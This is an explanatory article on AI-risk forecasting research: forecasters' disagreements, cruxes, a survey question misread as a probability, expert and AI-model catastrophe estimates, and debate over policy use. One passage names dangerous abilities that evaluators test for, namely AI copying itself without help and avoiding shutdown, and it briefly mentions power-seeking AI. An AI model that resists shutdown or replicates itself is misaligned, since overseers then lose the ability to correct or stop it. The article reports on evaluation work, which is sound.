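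At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

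Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each group could summarize the other's arguments. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% among the concerned and 30% among skeptics) to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

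The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change beliefs about 2100 as much as possible. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. For a typical pair, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

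Some arithmetic helps explain why the figure is so small. The probabilities below are hypothetical, except for the two overall estimates.

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 24% | 0.40% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 14% | 0.05% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

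An outsider who puts the finding at 40% expects the gap to shrink from 19.9 points to 17.8. The gap shrinks because the two people disagree about what evaluators will find. If both had put the finding at 40% and kept their other answers, the expected gap would not change. A crux therefore has to be something the two sides already disagree about, and participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament agreed much more about the near future than about 2100. The institute makes the related point that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

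Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes changes in the skeptics' views hard to see. If a skeptic moved from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would shrink by only about one point out of twenty, but her estimate would have risen tenfold, which is nearly half the distance to 20% on a logarithmic scale.

The institute also compared how much each person expected to learn from a crux with how much they would expect to learn from an oracle that knows whether the catastrophe will happen. In its example, a concerned participant initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Under the log score, she expects to gain 0.04 bits from learning whether the event happens and 0.81 bits from the oracle, so the crux is about 5% as informative. In each group, at least half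 the participants had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

But the most informative questions mostly differed between the two groups. The concerned cared about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. The question of whether their own peers would change their minds ranked highly for both. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, but it could also reflect social pressure.

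### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute's continuing survey of experts also compares forecasts with other people's opinions rather than with an outcome. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), contrasted the experts' forecasts with the faster progress that AI company leaders expected. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

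The experts had answered a different question, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Another reader noticed the discrepancy, and a critic who writes under the name titotal explained that predicting 23% of people will vote for a scenario is different from giving it a 23% probability of being true, just as forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

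The next table adapts titotal's example. It assumes an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise.

| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", scored by absolute error? | 20% |

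The second answer is the average, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%. The third is the median, which is 20% because she thinks that vote is more likely. The panel scores by squared error, which rewards reporting the average. An expert with the same view of her colleagues who answered 23% to the actual question would therefore think rapid progress only 4% likely. If she expected just 5% of them, rather than 20%, to choose "rapid" when it was wrong, the same answer would mean she thought it 21% likely.

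Nobody can convert the published figure into a probability, partly because nobody knows which question each person thought they were answering. The description ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The choice of scenarios is also a problem, because even the slow one has household robots loading and unloading dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030. An expert who expects less than that would still have to vote for "slow".

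The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that a vote can be scored, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. They also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but the question was one of the few in the survey about AI progress as a whole. Titotal suggested asking people for their own probability first and then for a prediction of the vote. The prediction could be scored, and readers would no longer have to guess people's own probabilities.

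### The panel's forecasts in 2026

More recent questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depend on a vote, but they ask for a probability. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

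Respondents then estimated when the vote would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047. For someone holding all the median expert's views, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in about 2057, so 2050 is not the date by which such a person would think AGI is as likely as not.

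Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to be more important than they had the previous summer. On a ten-point scale of technological impact by 2040, where electricity is an 8, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Someone who agreed exactly with the superforecasters in 2025 would have shared an opinion that most of them were still revising.

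The panel also underestimated AI progress on a question that resolved quickly. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen, so the score is a rough measure.

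The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates, from a survey in May and June, of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is far more likely than extinction. In September the institute published *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives estimates from four leading AI models for a similar event.

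| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are about two and a half to three times the experts'. The institute takes them seriously partly because an AI system matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. That test covers questions that resolve, so it has the same limitation as a superforecaster's record in geopolitics. The median also hides disagreement among the four models, whose estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

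The institute also asked the models how the risk would change if AI became more capable than expected. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

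### Should policy use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or derive it from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is possible for extinction by AI, which leaves only subjective judgment. They think a government shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions on people based on a judgment that nobody can check.

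The Forecasting Research Institute's study of concerned and skeptical forecasters supports part of this argument. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned forecasters started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups had chosen different sets of past cases, and after eight weeks of discussion they still had not agreed on how to choose between them.

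Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record shows skill at estimating the chances of very rare events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million adds only 0.0001 to her expected Brier score for that forecast. Even if none of the events happened, she would need to make about 300 independent forecasts before her record gave strong evidence that 1% was too high. A superforecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent score. Understated risks could also go undetected, so this problem is no reason to prefer the skeptics' 0.12%.

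The usual reply is that a government can't avoid acting on a probability. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the government weighs costs against expected losses, the measure is worth buying when it costs less than half the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. A government that declines the measure is treating the probability as too low to justify the cost, even if nobody writes a number down.

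| Cost, as a share of the loss | Worth buying if the risk is above | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Buy | Buy |
| 1% | 2% | Decline | Buy |
| 15% | 30% | Decline | Decline |

The reply shows that refusing to state a probability doesn't make a decision neutral, but not that anyone knows the right probability. A decision, like a bet, reveals only whether the government puts the probability above or below a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is very small, which in this example means the first row. Their advice is sound there because the skeptics and the concerned would both adopt the measure. In the second row, the answer depends on the disputed probability, and a government that waits for a reliable estimate is declining the measure in the meantime.

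One participant in the institute's study thought that policy should not depend on whether the risk of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. If we count such a loss as the catastrophe in the table, the participant is right about the first measure, which is worth taking at either probability, but wrong about the second, which is worth taking at 25% but not at 1%.
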